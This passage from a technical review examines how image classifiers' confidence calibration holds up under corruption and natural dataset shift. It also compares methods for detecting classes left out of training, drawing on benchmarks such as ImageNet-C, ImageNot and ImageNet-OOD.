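| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 0.227 / 0.392 / 0.670 | 0.551 / 0.726 / 0.899 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 | 0.165 / 0.299 / 0.572 | 0.503 / 0.667 / 0.835 |
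| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 0.215 / 0.349 / 0.633 | 0.577 / 0.754 / 0.922 |
| SVI | 2.9 / 6.4 / 18.7 | no result | 0.250 / 0.363 / 0.604 | no result |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 / 13.6 / 29.2 | 3.4 / 7.1 / 12.3 | 0.259 / 0.416 / 0.728 | 0.550 / 0.723 / 0.896 |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8 / 13.5 / 27.5 | 6.5 / 10.6 / 14.8 | 0.246 / 0.431 / 0.732 | 0.590 / 0.766 / 0.938 |

Temperature scaling improves on plain confidence in every column but is still poorly calibrated under strong corruption. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 rises from 2.2 points at the 25th percentile to 18.0 at the 75th, while the ensemble's rises from 3.1 to 11.0. On ImageNet, the ensemble's 75th percentile is 5.3 points, less than half that of any other method.

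The ensemble's lead in ECE therefore depends on the strength of the corruption. Dropout has a slightly lower ECE at the 25th percentile on both datasets and at the median on CIFAR-10. In Brier score and negative log-likelihood, the ensemble is best at every quartile on both datasets. (The CIFAR-10 table for negative log-likelihood seems to have its 25th and 75th percentile labels swapped, but this does not affect the ranking.)

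Ovadia and colleagues also write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. Their ImageNet figures support this for ECE but not for the proper scores. Dropout's confidence is closer to its accuracy, with a median ECE of 4.3 points against 7.2 for temperature scaling. But its forecasts are less useful overall, with a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.726) and negative log-likelihood (3.05 against 2.84).

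Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that most of the benefit came from the first five, though larger ensembles still helped. Since an ensemble has more weights than a single network, they also trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer, which roughly quadruples the number of weights. These networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the extra weights alone probably don't explain the ensemble's advantage.

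Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If five networks all predict "cat" with 90% confidence, the average is still 90%. If one of them predicts "dog" instead, the average for "cat" drops to about 72%. This improves calibration only if the networks disagree more often on images they misclassify. Five networks need five times the computation and storage of one.

The ranking was different on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved sideways. SVI had the lowest accuracy on the original digits but the best Brier score under large changes. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST does not predict the ranking on other datasets. They also found SVI difficult to use on ImageNet.

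Temperature scaling did best when the CIFAR-10 networks classified house numbers from SVHN, producing the highest entropy of all the methods, but ensembles were better calibrated on corrupted photographs. The choice of method could therefore depend on which of the two conditions was tested. High entropy on SVHN does not necessarily make the digits easier to separate from familiar photographs, because correcting an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, which raises the entropy of familiar photographs too.

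### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling converts the same logits into the same confidence. If a network produces nearly the same logits for clear and foggy photographs but makes more errors in fog, no single temperature can calibrate its confidence on both. In an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues on advertising data, the fitted temperature gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

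Kim and Kwon choose a temperature for each input, using information that softmax discards. Take the earlier photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the other classes. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the confidence at 66%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But it changes the free energy,

$$F(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

from about −4.4 to −1.4. Kim and Kwon estimate how free energy is distributed among correct and incorrect predictions, and use these distributions to adjust the temperature. Their method also requires some images unrelated to the classifier's task.

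Those unrelated images may account for most of the benefit. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) added photographs of textures to the data used to fit ordinary temperature scaling. On single models, this change worked at least as well under shift as the energy-based method, even when the task was to classify medical images. They recommend about one unrelated image for every ten ordinary calibration images.

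The trade-off was often worse calibration on familiar data, which occurred on five of the eight tasks. A general reduction in confidence would cause this. If a network is calibrated on clear images and overconfident on foggy ones, lowering its confidence everywhere makes it underconfident on the clear images. To avoid this, a method has to adjust its confidence for each input.

### Confidence should follow accuracy, not the size of the shift

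Ovadia and colleagues want predictions to become more uncertain as corruption gets stronger, "assuming shift degrades accuracy". If a network still gets 95% of heavily blurred photographs right, its average confidence should stay at 95%. Lowering it to 60% would produce an ECE of at least 35 points and send many correct predictions to a human for review.

Under some covariate shifts, a model's confidence should rise. In the one-dimensional example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the centres of the two curves moved inwards, towards the region where the label is uncertain. Moving them outwards by the same distance, to −3 and 3, would instead reduce the share of inputs in that region from about 2% to about 0.02%, so a model that has learned the rule should become more confident on average.

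The right level of confidence also differs between models on the same images. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on images altered by gradually increasing amounts. Between the unchanged and the most altered images, accuracy falls from 87% to 82% for a large CLIP model, which is trained to match images with text, and from 92% to 77% for a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. If both models were perfectly calibrated, CLIP would be less confident than ConvNeXt on the unchanged images and more confident on the most altered ones. A benchmark that rewarded the largest rise in uncertainty would rank ConvNeXt higher simply because it loses more accuracy.

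A model can be stable when its inputs change and still be unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) added artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier uses. Corruption changed the representations less in encoders trained on satellite and aerial images than in encoders trained on everyday photographs. The average similarity to the clean representation was 0.82 for the former and 0.61 for the latter, where 1 would mean the same arrangement of images. Yet the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images lost just as much of the information needed for classification.

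Their confidence also responded less to the corruption. About 14% of the total for these encoders, and 6% for the others, were wrong predictions made with over 90% confidence on images whose representation had moved more than most. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as evidence for a hypothesis, not proof of a cause, because the measurements are correlations from a single training run. The results do show how a representation that is insensitive to changes in the input can also hide the reason for a loss of accuracy.

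Very strong corruption may remove the information needed to identify the class. Lehmann and colleagues describe their changes as covariate shift only to the extent that the label can still be recovered from the image, and their densest artificial clouds cover the entire picture. If a cloud hides everything, the best possible forecast is the overall frequency of each class, so confidence should fall to that level. The tester can still compute calibration from the original labels.

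Some users want to know about a shift even if accuracy has not changed, since it may be an early sign of, for example, a failing sensor. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, treat detecting such shifts as a separate task and train a separate detector for it. The detector learns from images known to be ordinary and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and changed ones. It can be right to flag a blurred photograph even when the classifier is right to label that photograph with high confidence.

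### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes of source

Testers who apply synthetic corruption know exactly what changed and can increase its strength step by step, but they lack this control when the data come from a new camera, hospital or country. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on synthetic corruptions may not hold for these natural changes, so they tested mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and X-ray and retinal images from different sources.

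Natural changes often combine several kinds of dataset shift. In four of the eight tasks used by Roschewitz and colleagues, the class frequencies change as well. Suppose a particular appearance occurs in 90% of X-rays from patients with a disease and 10% of X-rays from patients without it. At a hospital where half of the patients are ill, a patient whose X-ray has this appearance has a 90% chance of having the disease. At a hospital where only 10% are ill, the chance is 50%. A model trained at the first hospital would be badly overconfident about these X-rays at the second, even if both used identical equipment. Poor calibration at a new hospital therefore does not by itself show that a change in the images caused it.

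A network can also rely on patterns specific to the source of its training data. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. For pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), the AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for ResNet-50 and from 0.935 to 0.810 for DenseNet-121.

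The reason may be that DenseNet-121 relied on the upper right lung. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network concentrated there in 15 of 18 confident, correct detections on the new X-rays and in all eight confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that procedures such as inserting a catheter on the right side had made pneumothorax unusually common there in the training data. Blurring the original X-rays would not reveal such a dependence. The apparent change in which network is better is less certain, because the original test set had only 202 images and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

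How the photographs in a natural test set were chosen can affect its calibration results. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. On a test set of only those 20 photographs, it would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy. Results on ImageNet-A therefore exaggerate the overconfidence of ResNet-50, and probably of networks that make similar errors.

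Whether a dataset contains known or new classes also depends on the classifier. SVHN's house numbers belong to new classes for a CIFAR-10 network, but a digit classifier has a correct label for each one. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) uses SVHN as a natural covariate shift for digit classifiers. It combines SVHN with MNIST and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and holds out one of the three as the changed source.

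### Which findings still hold for newer models

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that uncertainty estimates get worse as shift increases, whatever the method. Lehmann and colleagues found a severe version of this in 2026 with encoders that include DINOv3, a model trained without labels. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and ECE was below 4 points for both the satellite-trained and the general encoders. Accuracy fell to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and to 15% at the fifth, where ECE was between 32 and 82 points depending on the encoder. Almost all the models became overconfident, and at the highest cloud level, rejecting low-confidence predictions removed almost nothing.

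In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the opposite trend in some newer networks. The ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA fell as corruption increased on ImageNet-C, while that of the older ResNet, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer rose, as in the 2019 results. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the newer networks was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet images, and that of the older ones was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

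The difference comes from the networks' calibration on clean images. ConvNeXt classifies 86.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly but has an ECE of 9.4 points because its confidence is too low. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% mean confidence, and a corruption reduces these to 70% and 67%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, although confidence has fallen by only 10 points and accuracy by 16. ECE falls because the network's low initial confidence and the insufficient drop in confidence partly cancel out. On average, confidence still falls too little under shift in these networks, though the effect is smaller than in older ones.

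This advantage also depends on training. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again increased along with classification error. They attribute the ImageNet result to extensive pretraining on similar images rather than to the networks' design. Earlier, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that calibration deteriorated more slowly under shift in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, another non-convolutional design, than in other models.

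A good result on clean data is still a poor guide to calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings of their 16 encoders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and the third cloud level, τ was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for ECE. With 16 encoders each value is imprecise, but agreement with the clean-image rankings weakened as severity increased for all three kinds of corruption. The ECE rankings at the third and fifth cloud levels agreed much better (τ = 0.72). A test under moderate cloud would therefore have predicted the ECE ranking under heavy cloud better than a test on clean images.

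Temperature scaling also remains weak under strong shift. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling often improves on the uncorrected network but gets much worse under severe corruption, particularly noise. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth severity level and 3.4 points at the fifth.

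When a model is underconfident on clean images, the correction can do harm by removing an error that had been offsetting the effect of the shift. In the example with 77% confidence and 86% accuracy, the fitted temperature would be below 1, raising confidence on clean images to about 86%. If the corrected confidence then fell to 76% under corruption while accuracy fell to 70%, the gap would be 6 points, compared with 3 without the correction.

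Zhang and colleagues also obtained temperatures below 1, between 0.746 and 0.820. At the new hospital, ECE hardly changed, but average confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and diagnosis, for example from 72.1% to 76.4%. This rise was mathematically inevitable, because a temperature below 1 increases the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The result is a reason for caution about using the correction at a new site, but it does not by itself show that the shift caused the problem.

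The evidence for ensembles depends on how their members differ. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three networks drawn at random from a pool with several designs. These ensembles were better calibrated under natural shifts than single networks, whether the networks were trained from scratch or adapted from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower error under shift than fitting one afterwards. Adding texture images, which had helped single models, often made ensembles worse.

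Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles could not prevent the loss of calibration, but this newer result is weak evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks. They trained five small linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so every member received the same distorted representation of a cloudy image, and the members could differ much less than separate networks. The 2019 methods that changed only the last layer had a similar limitation, and on CIFAR-10 their median ECE was no better than that of plain confidence.

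But such ensembles have become harder to build. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that training and running several large pretrained models can be too expensive. It adds that networks adapted from the same pretrained model tend to reach similar solutions, so averaging them helps less than averaging networks trained from scratch.

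## Classes left out of training

A network can still classify a cat correctly when the image is foggy. But if a tester removes every deer image from the CIFAR-10 training data and then tests the network on a deer, all nine of its possible labels are wrong. The only good output is low confidence or, if the system allows it, no label. Researchers call this task open-set recognition. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for several kinds of detection, defines it as requiring a single classifier to classify inputs from known classes accurately and detect inputs from unknown ones.

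### Why ranking measures replace calibration

On deer alone, ECE equals the average confidence. Because a nine-class network's probabilities add up to one, the highest is always at least 11%, so its ECE on deer is at least 11 points. For a two-class network, the ECE on any new class is at least 50 points.

Adding photographs of known classes creates another problem, because ECE then depends on the proportion of deer, which the tester chooses. Suppose a network gets 95% of the known photographs right and every deer wrong. Its overall accuracy is 85.5% if a tenth of the test photographs show deer, but 47.5% if half do. If it gave every photograph a confidence of 85.5%, its ECE would be zero with a tenth deer and 38 points with half deer, although in both cases it gives deer the same confidence as known animals. AUROC does not depend on the proportion, because it compares one random deer with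 one random known photograph, and it would be 0.5 for this network in both cases.

Even without new classes, a model can be well calibrated but poor at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be right, or the reverse. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) gives the example of two hypothetical models that forecast whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident. Model B is right 40% of the time, and its confidence is 60% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. A has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right from wrong predictions, while B has an ECE of 40 points but an AUROC of 1. An investor who acts only on B's 60% forecasts would therefore always act on a correct forecast.

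The AUROC for detecting new classes does not measure whether the classifier labels known classes correctly. The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) uses for video clips, measures detection and classification together. At each threshold, the tester calculates the share of known inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, plots it against the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts, and measures the area under the resulting curve. If a system separates known from unknown inputs perfectly, its OSCR equals its accuracy on the known classes.

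This makes a large difference when the classifier is weak. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports results for a network trained on brain recordings of three of four types of epileptic seizure. On unknown recordings, plain confidence has an AUROC of 0.551 and an OSCR of 0.382. With a threshold that lets through 5% of the unknown recordings, the system accepts and correctly classifies only 8.4% of the known ones.

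### A new class between the known ones, and one beyond them

Whether a new class gets low confidence depends on where its inputs lie. Suppose two equally common classes differ in one feature, $x$, whose values form bell curves centred at −2 and 2 with variance 0.5. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the right-hand class is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{left} \mid x)} = \frac{(x+2)^2 - (x-2)^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 8x$$

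A network that has learned this rule exactly is perfectly calibrated on the known classes and classifies 99.8% of their inputs correctly.

For an input at 0, the log-odds are zero and the confidence is 50%, the lowest a two-class network can give. For an input at 6, the log-odds are 48 and the confidence is below 100% by only about $10^{-21}$. Yet a left-out class at 0 and one at 6 are equally unknown, because the training data contain no example of either. The confidence at 6 is high because softmax only compares how well the two known classes fit the input. Both fit very badly, but the left-hand class, 8 units away, fits far worse than the right-hand class, 4 units away.

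If the left-out classes also have a variance of 0.5, the AUROC can be calculated exactly:

| Centre of the left-out class | Confidence at the centre | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of distance to the nearest known centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 6 | almost 100% | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

An AUROC near zero means ranking by confidence puts almost every pair in the wrong order. Reversing the score would correct the order for the class at 6 but make it wrong for the class at 0.

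Distance works for both left-out classes because they differ from the known ones in a feature that the network uses. If a second feature, $y$, varies around 0 in the same way in both known classes, it does not help to tell them apart, so the log-odds are still $8x$ and the network can discard $y$. A left-out class centred at $x = 2$, $y = 5$ has the same values of $x$ as the right-hand class. Confidence and distance both have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 if they are calculated from $x$ alone, although the new class would be easy to see in a plot of $y$.

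### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures follow from the way people train classifiers. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart.
2. The network therefore has no reason to learn a feature that marks an unseen class, unless that feature also helps to separate the known ones.
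3. Without such features, known and unseen inputs can look the same in the network's internal representation. No score based on that representation can then separate them. This includes confidence, because the last layer calculates the logits from the same representation.
4. Even if the representation does contain useful features, which ones are useful depends on the unseen class, and nobody has examples of it in advance.
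5. Confidence and entropy measure uncertainty about which known label is right. This is different from uncertainty about whether any of them is right, since a familiar image can be ambiguous and an unfamiliar one can fit a single label well.

They conclude that no change to the scoring formula can solve the problem, because the classifier was built to answer another question.

To demonstrate the third step, Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of the test photographs correctly, but telling a cat from a truck does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The features the network computed for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

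A network can confidently misclassify examples of a new class even if that class does not resemble a known one. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it classified clearly recognisable dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures uncertainty by how much a prediction changes when the network's parameters change slightly. This method can fail on unknown inputs that closely resemble known classes, and the paper attributes the failure to overlapping classes rather than to the uncertainty estimate. But classes can overlap in the photographs themselves or only in the features a network has learned. Networks trained on both cats and dogs can usually tell them apart, so the overlap in the dog test must come from the features this network learned.

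### The oracle experiment

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the detection error comes from missing features in two residual networks and two Vision Transformers, each trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One source of new classes was ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from the larger ImageNet-21k, chosen from classes that do not overlap in meaning with those 1,000.

For each network, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate known from new images using labelled examples of both, which a real detector never has. If even the oracle cannot separate some held-out images, the network's features probably do not distinguish them. The researchers therefore call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 irreducible error. The name is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate more images than the oracle's flat one. Li and colleagues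 themselves describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible result.

Some of the error also comes from relevant features that are present but obscured by irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues reduced the representation to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, choosing the number that gave the best result on the new images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the 32 directions calculated for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting images from two other collections, which supports the fourth step of the argument.

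The fifth step used ordinary ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label, such as a picture containing objects from two known classes. The networks were much less certain about these than about other images of known classes. This was appropriate, but it made the photographs hard to distinguish from images of new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite error on a collection of striped textures, where they were about as confident as on ordinary ImageNet images.

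Li and colleagues also consider two alternatives to a standard classifier. One is to estimate how common an input is in the training data and flag the rare ones. In their example, known inputs are normally distributed around 0 and new inputs around 2, both with variance 1. Flagging the inputs that are least likely under the true training distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. However, the best rule depends on the new class as well as the known ones. Flagging the largest values gives 0.92, but would give 0.08 if the new class were centred at −2.

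The other option is to add an output for "something else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. The network then classified bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes.

### Epistemic uncertainty and more data

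A common reply is that detection should use only epistemic uncertainty and ignore the aleatoric uncertainty of ambiguous images. With several networks, or a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ of one network, the total can be divided:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\bigr] + I(y; \theta)$$

The left side is the entropy of the average prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. The last term measures how much the predictions disagree, which is the epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives cat 100% and the other gives dog 100%, the average prediction is the same, but all the uncertainty is epistemic.

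Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data on known classes, only one set of parameters would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement between plausible parameters on any input, including those from new classes. But deer are still a new class however many photographs of cats the training set contains. They tested this by training a linear layer on fixed features, using images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added data, detection of new classes got worse and approached the result of a single network without any epistemic uncertainty.

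The objection is convincing for models like this one, where the known data eventually determine all the parameters. In the one-feature example, enough inputs near −2 and 2 determine that the slope of the log-odds is 8, which also determines the prediction for an input of 6. A more flexible model could have parameters that affect only predictions near 6. Data from the known classes would never determine those parameters, so the model could stay uncertain there. The experiment with a linear layer does not show whether an ensemble of large, separately trained networks is more like the one-feature model or the flexible one.

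### Richer features and more accurate classifiers

Li and colleagues show that detection is not guaranteed to succeed, but they do not show that it usually fails. A network that separates many classes needs many features, and some of these may also distinguish a new class. In the example with two features, suppose there is a third known class at $x = 0$, $y = 5$. The network can no longer discard $y$, and distance can now separate the left-out class at $x = 2$, $y = 5$ from the known ones. Confidence still does not help, because the network assigns an input at the centre of the left-out class to the third class with log-odds of 21.

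In practice, confidence does carry some information about new classes. *TriScore* (2026) includes results for four standard splits, in which a network trains on some of a dataset's classes and the rest serve as unknowns. TinyImageNet is a 200-class selection from ImageNet. Plain confidence got these results:

| Dataset | Known classes | Left-out classes | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 0.961 | 12.4% |
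| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.855 | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 50 | 0.805 | 54.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 0.717 | 65.0% |

All four AUROCs are well above 0.5, but outside MNIST more than half of the left-out images are mistaken for known classes. The average AUROC is 0.834, compared with 0.835 for the much more complicated TriScore method and 0.849 for a score based on the nearest training examples.

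A better classifier may help more than a better score. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on splits like these with three methods. They found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for the unknown ones. Some of this correlation probably reflects the datasets, since MNIST is easy in both respects and TinyImageNet is hard in both. Longer training and stronger data augmentation raised both accuracy and AUROC on TinyImageNet alone, which is more direct evidence. The simple baseline achieved the best published results on four of six benchmarks with such improvements and with the largest logit, instead of the largest probability, as the score.

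On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues tested networks of several designs on 1,000 new classes that resemble the known ones ("Hard") and 1,000 that do not ("Easy"). The correlation was 0.88 for the Hard classes and 0.63 for the Easy ones. Among residual networks alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Their explanation is that training with a proper scoring rule gives good calibration if there is enough data, so a more accurate network should also be better at giving low confidence when it might be wrong. This argument only covers inputs from the training distribution. The network in the one-feature example is perfectly calibrated and almost perfectly accurate, but it still makes predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs from the class at 6. The correlation is therefore better understood as an empirical pattern, which may arise because accurate networks learn more features.

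In later tests, accuracy was less closely related to the detection of new classes among the most accurate classifiers. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 525 ImageNet classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and detection. Among the most accurate fifth, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on how difficult the new classes were. For those classifiers, detection correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well confidence separated right from wrong predictions on known classes. Li and colleagues found that detection in 54 models improved almost linearly as accuracy rose to about 75%, then varied much more at higher accuracies.

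Accuracy and detection can also move in opposite directions. The method proposed in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) detects unknown kinds of network attack much better than its competitors but is less accurate on known kinds. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) examines methods that keep updating a neural network on the images it receives after training. These methods aim to improve accuracy on corrupted images of known classes, but they have difficulty doing this while also rejecting images of unknown classes, some of which are used in the updates.

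The evidence for using the largest logit is mixed too. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that scores sensitive to the size of a network's features consistently do well on large datasets. Softmax partly hides this size. Galil and colleagues found that the largest logit did worse than plain confidence for most of their classifiers, though it improved their best one, a large Vision Transformer, by 10.6%.

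Richer features reduce the error but have not removed it. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained without labels on a very large collection of internet images. On ImageNet-OOD, its irreducible error was still above 5%, meaning that even the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95. Real detectors did worse. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known classes, they also accepted 56% of images from new classes when using plain confidence and 45% when using the largest logit. For a 50-layer residual network, the figures were 77% and 80%.

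### Choosing which classes to leave out

On CIFAR-10, testers usually pick six of the ten classes at random for training, treat the other four as unknown, and average the results over five such splits. The 210 possible splits are not equally difficult. If the known classes are the six animals, all the unknown ones are vehicles. If the tester keeps cats and leaves out dogs, the test contains a pair that people also consider similar. An average over five random splits mixes easier and harder splits in unknown proportions.

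Leaving out a class also changes how hard it is to classify the others. The seizure study left out each of four types in turn, and accuracy on the remaining three ranged from 55% to 74%. If detection of the left-out class differs between two rounds, the cause could be the class itself or the difficulty of classifying the other three.

Vaze and colleagues instead chose their Easy and Hard classes by how similar they were in meaning to the known ones. They found that this similarity affected detection much more than "openness", an older measure of difficulty that depends only on the number of unknown classes.

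In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) split the 1,000 ImageNet classes by visual similarity. They calculated the average representation of each class in an 18-layer residual network, then repeatedly merged the two most similar groups of classes until two groups were left. They took 266 known classes from one group and 266 left-out classes from the other, and called the result ImageNot. Because both halves come from ImageNet, a network should not be able to recognise images of the left-out classes by differences in how they were collected.

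A 50-layer residual network classified 76% of the known ImageNot images correctly. With entropy as the score, its AUROC for separating left-out images from known ones was 0.869, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of known images, it flagged only 38% of the left-out ones.

Averaging five networks raised the AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.874. Temperature scaling also made little difference to detection. With two classes, it cannot change the order of the confidences, since it moves them all towards or away from 50% together. With 266 classes, it can change the order somewhat, but it uses no information about new classes.

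Belghazi and Lopez-Paz describe ImageNot as a challenging test because the two halves have similar image statistics. The clustering may make it easier in another way, because very similar classes merge early and end up in the same half. Few left-out classes should therefore closely resemble a known class. A random split would separate more pairs of similar classes.

Galil and colleagues graded the difficulty of left-out classes. They took new classes from ImageNet-21k and first removed those that would make the test unfair. They removed "bear" because the known classes include "brown bear", and "pool table" because its pictures usually contain pool balls, which are a known class. They also removed classes with fewer than 200 images.

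The grading uses each classifier's own confidence:

1. Calculate the average confidence on 150 images of every new class. Higher confidence means that the class is harder to detect.
2. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
3. Select 11 groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), at equal steps through the sorted list.
4. Test the classifier on 50 other images of each class in these groups.

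At level 10, detection was close to chance for all 525 classifiers. One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which differs from the monarch, a class used in training, by a black line across its hind wings. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Much of this confusion comes from how alike the photographs look, and whether a system should flag a viceroy depends on what the system is used for. Galil and colleagues let users remove such pairs from the test.

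Apart from a few classes like this, the difficulty of a class varied widely between classifiers, and most new classes appeared at every difficulty level for at least one classifier. A fixed collection of hard examples can therefore be unfair. ImageNet-O, an earlier test, consists of images of new classes chosen because a particular ResNet-50 gave them high confidence. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, all the other classifiers did better on it than ResNet-50.

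A drawback of grading each classifier separately is that two classifiers at level 5 are tested on different images. Galil and colleagues show that classifiers can still be compared at level 10. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest group than B does on B's. A should do at least as well on B's hardest group as on its own, so it should also beat B on that group. The proof assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence are those with the lowest AUROC, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A similar argument applies to level 0, but not to the levels in between.

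An average over the levels can hide differences between them. CLIP, used without any training on the known classes, had a better average AUROC than 96% of the other models but was below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP compares images with class names, and names such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word.

### When pretraining has already shown the model the new class

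Many current classifiers are first trained on a large collection of images and then adapted to a smaller dataset with fewer classes. Removing deer from the smaller dataset does not make them new to the network if the larger collection contained thousands of deer. The network may have kept the features that distinguish a deer from a horse, even though it no longer has an output for "deer".

Pretraining on the supposedly left-out classes affects several of the results above. Vaze and colleagues noticed that their Vision Transformer detected new classes better than its accuracy would predict, and they point out that it had trained on ImageNet-21k, which includes classes from both their Easy and Hard sets. ImageNet-OOD also comes from ImageNet-21k, and Li and colleagues found a sudden rise in AUROC on it among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with hardly any difference in accuracy.

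Galil and colleagues also took their new classes from ImageNet-21k, and pretraining on that dataset improved detection. Up to difficulty level 3, it helped more than any other training method they tested. At harder levels, it helped less than knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs. Exposure to the new classes during pretraining therefore does not alone determine the ranking, but it makes it hard to attribute a network's success to its design.

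Such a result is still useful to someone who plans to use the same pretrained model and expects new classes that were common in its pretraining images. It is a poor guide to performance on a new disease or a newly designed product. DINOv2's remaining 5% error would likely be larger for classes absent from its pretraining images, since those images came from the internet and probably included many of the objects in ImageNet-OOD.

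Belghazi and Lopez-Paz avoided the problem by starting every tested network from random weights and training it only on the 266 known classes. They sorted the classes with a network trained on all 1,000, but they did not use that network in the detection tests.

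## Why another dataset is a different test from left-out classes

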